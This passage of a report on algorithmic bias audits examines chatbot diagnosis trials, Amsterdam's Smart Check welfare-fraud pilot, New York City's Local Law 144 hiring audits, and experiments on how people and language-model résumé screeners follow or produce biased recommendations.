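The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, well below their score when tested without users, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick out the right answer. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, and the users' final answers were hardly better, at 38.7%.

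Tests without real users did not predict these failures. Models could score above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

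Bean and colleagues set out to measure accuracy, not bias, although their supplement breaks the results down by sex. Their participants used the models between August and October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly, so the figures are not reliable estimates for current chatbots. A similar trial could test for bias by comparing users with different levels of education or English fluency, since people who describe their symptoms less fully may get worse advice from the same model.

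A newer trial suggests that better answers alone may not be enough for people to identify skin conditions correctly. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports that the trial involved 2,345 Americans. Lutton's *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (2026) reports that participants who searched the web were right 7.9% of the time, and those with an AI tool 22.8%. A third group used a similar tool that, without their knowledge, displayed dermatologists' answers, and they were right only 36.2% of the time.

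## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

Unlike the diagnosis experiments, Amsterdam's trial could affect how people were treated. The city tested a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) on real welfare applicants, and a flag could lead to questions about their bank account or a visit to their home. The city had already found bias in the model and had apparently corrected it, but in the live test in 2023, bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

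Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to detect childcare benefits fraud, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte both approved Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model.

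The city also let outsiders examine the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* introduces its joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, which officials ran on the real data before returning the totals.

### Features, labels and threshold

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and be right about them more often. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

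Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to trace back to the features. The threshold for the risk score was 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods.

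The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This sample was unrepresentative, because the people investigated were usually already under suspicion. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If past investigators had been too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more errors.

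### The city's measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports uses the first version of the model to show how much the verdict depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
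| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because an auditor can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications, while the false positive rate requires knowing the true status of applicants who weren't flagged (the selective labels problem).

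But equal false positive shares can conceal unequal risks for honest people:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that does not warrant investigation

The table implies that, if the labels were right, 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others did not warrant investigation. If the city had met its target by bringing both false positive shares to exactly 14%, the false positive rates would still have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for the others. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants would have been about a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

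### The first test and the correction

In May 2022, city analysts ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

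The city also examined its caseworkers' errors, which few institutions do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example with 100 people from each group, 60 of the non-Western people and 40 of the Western people have the label "investigation-worthy". The developers could count each labelled non-Western case as 0.83 of a case and each labelled Western case as 1.25, and swap these weights for cases without the label. Half of each group's weighted cases would then have the label, so features that merely hint at nationality would be less useful for predicting it.

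The correction nearly closed the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The developers had corrected only for nationality, and some other gaps grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference increased. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they warrant investigation, which is slightly too strong. A model that flags two groups equally often, and is wrong about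 the same share of flags in each, also has equal false positive shares, but it misses more of the real problems in the group that has more of them.

### The live pilot

According to the city, the pilot ran from April to August 2023. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), citing the city's final evaluation, reports that Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Staff went through a checklist of six questions for each flagged application. One was whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The city hoped the checklist would stop staff from simply confirming the flags. If an application still looked doubtful, an enforcement specialist investigated and gave advice, and another employee made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

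Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. The reporters also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

Every wrong flag counts equally in these figures. A flag that a staff member cleared with the checklist may have delayed the applicant by a few days, while one that led to a home visit could have been traumatic. To complete the audit, the city would have had to compare the groups again at the investigation stage.

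Accounts differ on whether the model outperformed the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application warranted investigation barely changed. But according to Çapkurt, the city concluded that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Openresearch.amsterdam, a website for research about the city, also reports fewer false positives.

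Part of the disagreement may be over whether to measure the share of flags that are wrong or the number of people wrongly flagged. Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of every 1,000 applicants and half of those flags are wrong, while a model flags 260 and 40% are wrong. The model's flags are more accurate, but it wrongly flags 104 people instead of 35. The pilot could not settle the disagreement because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months for comparison.

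In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. The city had required that unintended discrimination be ruled out with certainty, but its bias analysis was inconclusive. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been hard to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", a much stronger description than the evaluation supported. The council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

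### Possible causes of the reversal

Problem cases were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. No one has established why the bias changed direction, but there are several plausible explanations.

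One possible explanation is chance. An unknown number of the pilot's 408 flags were wrong. If half were wrong, and men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men. The 95% confidence interval for women's risk of being wrongly flagged would run from about 6% lower than men's to nearly 60% higher. The true difference could therefore have been zero, or large enough to worry about.

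The applicants may also have changed. The first test used applications from 2021 and early 2022, when pandemic restrictions were sometimes in force. People who lose work in a lockdown may have different finances from those who apply a year later. The totals the city gave the reporters can show a change in the mix of nationalities or ages, but not in applicants' assets or housing.

Another possibility is that the correction was too strong for the new applicants. The right weights depend on how strongly nationality and the label are correlated in the training data. If that correlation was weaker in 2023, the same weights would push the model too far the other way. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, quotes a researcher who had studied the subject in consultation with Amsterdam's city executive and concluded that fairness formulas "don’t always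 deliver on their promises". Overcorrection would explain the reversal for nationality but not the one for sex, which the developers had not corrected for. It might have contributed indirectly, since the correction made the model harsher on full-time parents, who are probably mostly women.

Biased labels could have affected both the model and the measurement of its errors. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided the application was in order. If staff were more likely to find fault with migrants, they would confirm more of the flags on migrants, and more of the "wrong" flags would appear to fall on Dutch applicants. The pilot's pattern matches the one the city had found in its caseworkers' errors, which would fit this explanation. However, staff also judged the flags in the first test, which showed the opposite pattern. Biased judgement can explain the reversal only if the bias changed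 between the tests, perhaps because decisions now had consequences or because of the checklist.

The evidence is also weaker because officials could not reproduce the original split between training and test data when they reran the analysis for the reporters, and some results for the corrected model differed from the city's own bias report. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

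### A live pilot as an audit

A live pilot is an end-to-end audit of limited size and duration. The institution uses the tool on real cases, follows them to a decision and then chooses whether to keep it. Galdón-Clavell notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that use them, and a pilot can provide such evidence before a system becomes permanent. The main drawback is that the tool's errors affect real people. As the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred".

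A pilot is much more informative if the institution chooses the measure of bias and the groups to compare before seeing any results. Someone who can choose afterwards will nearly always find a measure that supports the verdict they want. The reporters' data cover eight characteristics, some of which overlap. With eight independent comparisons, each tested at the usual 5% level, an unbiased model would have about a one in three chance of failing at least one.

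The institution also has to decide how large a gap it would tolerate. Amsterdam set an impossible standard by requiring certainty. Çapkurt, vice-chair of a city data commission that had approved Smart Check, objects that nobody can exclude bias with certainty and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. A workable rule might require the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within a stated limit.

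That limit determines the sample size. Under the assumptions above, a pilot would need about 5,500 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference between men and women. That is three and a half times as many as Amsterdam's pilot had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months, which at the same pace would have brought the total close to 5,500. But he also wanted to keep refining the model, and results from different versions can't simply be added together.

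Amsterdam could also have compared the model with its caseworkers by randomly assigning applications to one or the other, much as Dane County randomised its risk score. Staff could have checked a random sample of unflagged applications to find out what the model missed. Ideally, the people judging whether a flag was right would not know whether it came from the model or a caseworker.

The stopping rule should require stronger evidence at early checks than at the final one, because an auditor who looks at the results every week and stops at the first significant gap may well be stopping because of chance. But a pilot that may be harming people should not have to continue until the harm is beyond doubt. The rule should also cover an inconclusive result, which is what Amsterdam got. Ending the pilot by default puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the tool, which seems right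 when the alternative is to keep investigating people on doubtful grounds.

### The Participation Council's objections

Some of the people Smart Check would score had opposed it from the start. In autumn 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefits recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, the council replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

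At that rate, the pilot's 1,582 applications would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. Even if Smart Check had caught them all, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody notices them until later. The city removed age and some other variables in response to the council's advice, but it went ahead with the pilot. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was supposed to begin.

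People who followed the project draw opposite lessons from it. Some think the audit worked because the city looked for bias in live use, found signs of it and stopped after 1,582 applications, before the system could affect many more people. If the city had relied on its earlier test, it would have judged the model sound and introduced it.

Others argue that the city should never have tried such a system on people who depend on the city for money. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality might leave bias against other groups, such as migrant women. In November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) goes further and calls for a ban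 on risk profiling by public authorities in social security, law enforcement and migration. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, also reports strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.

The application form told people about Smart Check and let them opt out, but none of the more than 1,500 applicants did. This is weak evidence that they consented. Some may not have minded, but others may have missed the notice, or needed money urgently and not wanted to look as if they had something to hide.

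The second view is more convincing about this pilot, because the city could probably have found the reversal before any of the model's flags led to an investigation. In 2022, it had tested the first model on applications that had already been through the normal process. In 2023, it could have tested the corrected model in the same way on new applications, and seen that it flagged different groups, while caseworkers went on making the decisions. This test would not have shown how staff respond to real flags, and it would still have used applicants' data.

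After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described this as "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

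## Résumé screening under New York City's bias audit law

Amsterdam audited its welfare model voluntarily, but New York City employers are legally required to audit some of the software they use to screen job applicants. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues (2024) in *Null Compliance*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

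The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can bring a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool with poor results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

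### The calculation

The required measure is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 90 of 300 men and 48 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8, which equals the usual benchmark.

Many tools score each applicant and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the sample median. A full audit compares two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and all 14 combinations of sex and category, which makes 23 ratios.

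If the data come from the employer's own applicants, the audit measures the tool on real inputs, which the laboratory test of the UK's police software did not do. But the audit doesn't cover what happens after the tool produces its output.

### What the ratio leaves out

The calculation does not include recruiters' choices after they see the score or, if the tool only produces scores, the employer's own cut-off. In this invented example, men's and women's scores have the same median, but men's scores are more spread out, so there are more men at both the top and the bottom.

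| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants scored | 500 | 500 | |
| Above the median score | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Among the top 100, whom the employer interviews | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The published ratio would be a perfect 1.0. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of the median because employers set their own thresholds.

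The data may also come mostly from other companies, because the rules let an auditor pool applications from many employers that use the same vendor's tool. If one employer supplies 500 of 100,000 applications, its own results will hardly affect the ratio, however unequal they are. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They also found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue with identical figures. Pooling is a plausible and lawful explanation, but an applicant to one of these companies learns little about how that company uses the tool.

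*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an auditor may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the report discloses the omission. The rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

The ratio also doesn't reflect who applied. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders point out in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* that an employer that accepts 50 of 100 male applicants and one of two female applicants has a ratio of 1.0. They also describe an imaginary company with a reputation for not hiring women, so that only very strong women apply, which then makes sure to accept men and women at equal rates. A model trained on its records would require stronger qualifications from women but still select both groups equally often. To notice the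 problem, an auditor would have to compare the applicants with the wider population. The arithmetic is correct, though two of the three authors work for Eticas, an auditing firm that sells this broader kind of audit.

The law requires no figures on age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying. Yet the first algorithmic hiring case that the federal employment regulator settled was about age. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of the same software could have shown equal results by race and sex.

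Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people, but Wright and colleagues found that the exclusion removed 20% of the ratios from published audits, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### How a tool falls outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rules say that this happens when an employer does one of the following:

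- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached

An employer can avoid the audit requirement by saying that a recruiter makes the decision and treats the software's score as one factor among several. Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one of them will need an audit.

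A score's official weight can be very different from its influence. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a tool's score, work experience and education. No criterion outweighs the others, so the law does not apply. But if nearly all the applicants have similar degrees and experience, the score determines who gets an interview.

Some limit of this kind is defensible, since a city might not want to demand a yearly audit of every tool that a recruiter glances at, and the exemption may encourage employers to rely less on software. But employers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Outsiders can't see how a recruiter weighs a score, and the law gives job seekers no formal way to challenge that decision. One company that Wright and colleagues studied published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

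### The search for published audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 trained students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students acted as keen job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each company. The researchers identified 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

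These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because a company without a published audit may have no such tool, may believe that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also favored companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it contains relatively few employers of warehouse or kitchen staff, for example. The students did not apply for jobs, so they may have missed notices that candidates receive only after applying.

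Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but this is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because employers can choose whether to publish. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

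An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit. The risk from federal regulators has probably shrunk since the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines, but private suits are still possible.

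### The audits themselves

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool remains in use.

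In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, whereas the earlier study found only nine of 386 ratios below that level. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If each ratio had the earlier study's 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, and an audit had 23 independent ratios, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The most selected group in each comparison also has a ratio of 1 by definition, which lowers the share of all ratios that fall below 0.8.

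Low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern. Some low ratios may be due to chance. If an unbiased tool selects half of all applicants, it will still select fewer than 40% of a group of 50 about 6% of the time.

Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these people far outnumbered the others. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let *a* be the number of known applicants from a group, *s* the number of them whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere between these limits:

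s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

For example, if a tool selects 50% of men and 180 of 400 women, the women's ratio is 0.9. But suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, and their ratio from 0.6 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 200 the tool selected.

On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require.

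About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors generated the scores with a random number function, which practically guarantees similar results for every group in a large sample. Others used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such audits can reassure applicants, but they contain no information about the tool.

### Enforcement

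The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

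Those 32 companies were probably among the more compliant, since an employer that had published no audit would not have been selected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers with published audits.

Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in the period. When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by phoning the city's information line, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if three-quarters of genuine complaints had also been misdirected, the two received would imply only about eight in two years. The more basic obstacle is that rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, let alone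 how much weight the score had.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to follow up fully on the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

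Enforcement may become tougher. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Its other advice is mostly about prices and subscriptions, so DCWP will have to divide its attention between those areas and hiring software.

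New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including in hiring. It does not change private employers' duties.

### Fair rankings and human choosers

Even with full compliance, the audits would show only what the tool recommends. Experiments give some idea of what happens next.

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021) tested whether a fairer list leads to fairer hiring. They recruited about 1,000 people online to act as employers and showed them candidates from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire help for odd jobs. The jobs were shopping, staffing an event and helping someone move house. Some participants saw a ranking based on TaskRabbit's own, and others saw one that an algorithm had adjusted to make women more prominent.

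The adjusting algorithm, which came from research at LinkedIn, works down the list and checks the mix of candidates at every position. If the target is 30% women, the top four must include at least one woman and the top ten at least three. Checking every position matters because people tend to choose from the top of a list.

The fairer ranking generally led participants to select more women. It helped less with moving jobs, where participants tended to prefer men regardless of where women appeared in the ranking. It also worked better when the women's profiles were similar to the men's. The same algorithm, with the same guarantee about the list, therefore affected hiring differently across jobs. An auditor who measured only the share of women near the top of the list would have missed this difference.

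The participants were not spending their own money or letting a stranger into their home, so their choices may differ from those of real customers. TaskRabbit is also a simpler market than most. A company usually interviews candidates before it hires them, and the interviews can add or remove bias.

### Biased recommendations and human choosers

An employer that avoids an audit because "a human decides" is implicitly relying on that person to resist a biased tool. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist such tools. Its 528 participants screened résumés for 16 occupations across 1,526 hiring scenarios. The candidates' names and memberships signalled whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled résumé quality so that race would not coincide with merit.

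Participants made some choices alone and others with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, which let them control how biased they were. Some sets favoured no race, and others favoured one race moderately or severely.

Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured it in up to 90% of cases. If two groups of equal size and qualifications received 90% and 10% of the places, the impact ratio would be about 0.11. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant followed the bias under some conditions.

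This is a serious problem for the law's definition of a covered tool, because a recruiter could sincerely report that the score was a minor factor and still choose nearly the same people as the software. The employer would then have no duty to audit a tool that in practice determines who gets an interview.

The 90% figure is probably near the upper end for real hiring. Participants had equally good candidates and little else to go on, so they lost nothing by following the recommendation. They were also not professional recruiters with a vacancy to fill. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had case records and experience, departed from their tool's recommendations much more often.

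Wilson and colleagues also tried a possible remedy. Before the screening, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links, for example, a race with high-status work. Taking the test raised the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13%. The gain was modest compared with the effect of the biased recommendations, and the experiment does not show how long it would last.

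### Realistic prompts as a condition of use

An employer's instructions to a tool can also change its results. This matters more now that employers can ask a general-purpose language model to read résumés, using a prompt that may describe the company, the job and how selective to be. A vendor or auditor who tests the model with a short, generic prompt is testing it under different conditions from the employer's.

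Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured the difference. Their method resembles Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiments, with a model in place of the employer. They gave each model résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different races and sexes, and compared how often it recommended an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models.

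In earlier studies that used simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, despite the instruction not to discriminate. Where rates differed, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

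An auditor's response to a 12-point gap in interview rates would depend on how selective the employer is. With rates of 62% and 50%, the impact ratio is 0.81, just above the benchmark. With rates of 22% and 10%, it is 0.45. So a test with a lenient prompt could miss a problem that is severe for a selective employer, even if the gap in points is the same.

The models also inferred race from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, so removing names from résumés would not fully solve the problem. Reading the models' explanations would not be enough either, because they gave no sign that race or sex had influenced the answer.

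Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. They looked for patterns of activity that differed by race or sex, and neutralised those patterns while the model read a résumé. This usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. But the method requires access to the inside of the model, which an employer that rents a commercial chatbot does not have.

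This bias is the opposite of the one most experiments have found in human employers. If a company used such a model to choose interviewees and its managers then favoured white men, the two biases could partly cancel out in the hiring figures.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the leading companies have since replaced them. The size of the gaps, and perhaps their direction, may differ in the tools employers use now. An annual audit is poorly suited to this pace of change, because a vendor could switch to a new model a month after the audit and the employer could rewrite the prompt at any time. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every audit state the tool's version number. An audit of a language model should also include the prompt.

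### The case for a narrow audit

The law's defenders can argue that a simple measure employers use is better than a thorough one nobody can afford. Calculating an impact ratio requires only the number of applicants and selections in each group, so the auditor does not need to see inside the model. The auditor also does not need to know which rejected applicants would have been good employees, which avoids the selective labels problem found in the bail studies.

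In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) compare algorithm audits with financial audits. Investors can compare companies' accounts because auditors check them all against the same published standards. Lam and colleagues argue that if an algorithm audit likewise has a precise, narrow scope and public criteria, the auditor can reach a clear verdict on each criterion and readers will know what it means. They prefer that the company run the tests and the auditor verify the evidence, because this costs less and auditors do not have to judge their own testing.

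The people making this argument have an interest in the matter because they work at BABL AI, which carries out Local Law 144 audits. But they are not naive about what such audits miss, since one of them, Shea Brown, sees most of the risk in how people interact with the algorithm.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment also partly supports the narrow audit. If recruiters follow a tool nine times out of ten, measuring its recommendations captures most of what happens to applicants. The audit is least informative where people often depart from the tool, as some of Sühr and colleagues' participants did when hiring movers.

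New York's audits have been less comparable in practice than in theory. More than half of those Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. The city could fix these faults cheaply with a standard format and a public archive while keeping the impact ratio as a simple measure.

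Enforceability is a stronger point in the law's favour, at least for audits that exist. Because the requirements are specific, the Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems in documents that DCWP had already checked. A vaguer duty to "ensure fairness" would have given them much less to check. The exemption for tools that merely inform a human decision makes the law hard to enforce. Wright and colleagues propose to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That seems right, because the evidence suggests people can follow a tool closely even when it officially carries little weight in their decisions.

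An employer that knows its applicants' race and sex can calculate impact ratios for interviews and job offers as easily as for the software's recommendations. It should publish all of these ratios, because publishing only a good final ratio would revive the "bottom line" defence that the Supreme Court rejected in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

Publishing the later ratios would also give applicants a basis for comparison. At present, a candidate who finds an audit with a ratio of 0.85 may want a person to read the application instead. The employer usually has no duty to agree, and no law requires it to disclose how biased its human reviewers are. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, but nobody has published an audit of whatever replaced them.

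## What the cases show about choosing an audit design

New York City requires the same calculation for every hiring tool. In the other cases, researchers, inspectors and journalists used half a dozen methods, and their findings depended heavily on which records and people they had access to.

| Case | How use departed from the tested or intended conditions | Effect of people on the gap | What revealed it | Still unmeasured |
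|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington County | No threshold, and five faces for every search | Unknown | Journalists' questions, and a public test at the default setting | Deputies' wrong choices, by race |
| Britain | Worse images and a far larger database | Unknown | Laboratory test and inspection | Whom officers wrongly pursued, by ethnicity |
| Virginia | Judges rejected most recommendations for leniency | No clear change after adoption, but longer sentences for Black defendants at equal scores | Sentencing records around a cut-off and a start date | How people in custody would have behaved |
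| Kentucky | Some courts used the score much more than others | Wider after adoption | Court records before and after a new law | Most judges' reasons |
| Dane County | The judge often disagreed with the score | No clear change by race, possibly wider by sex | Randomised provision | The effect of always showing the score |
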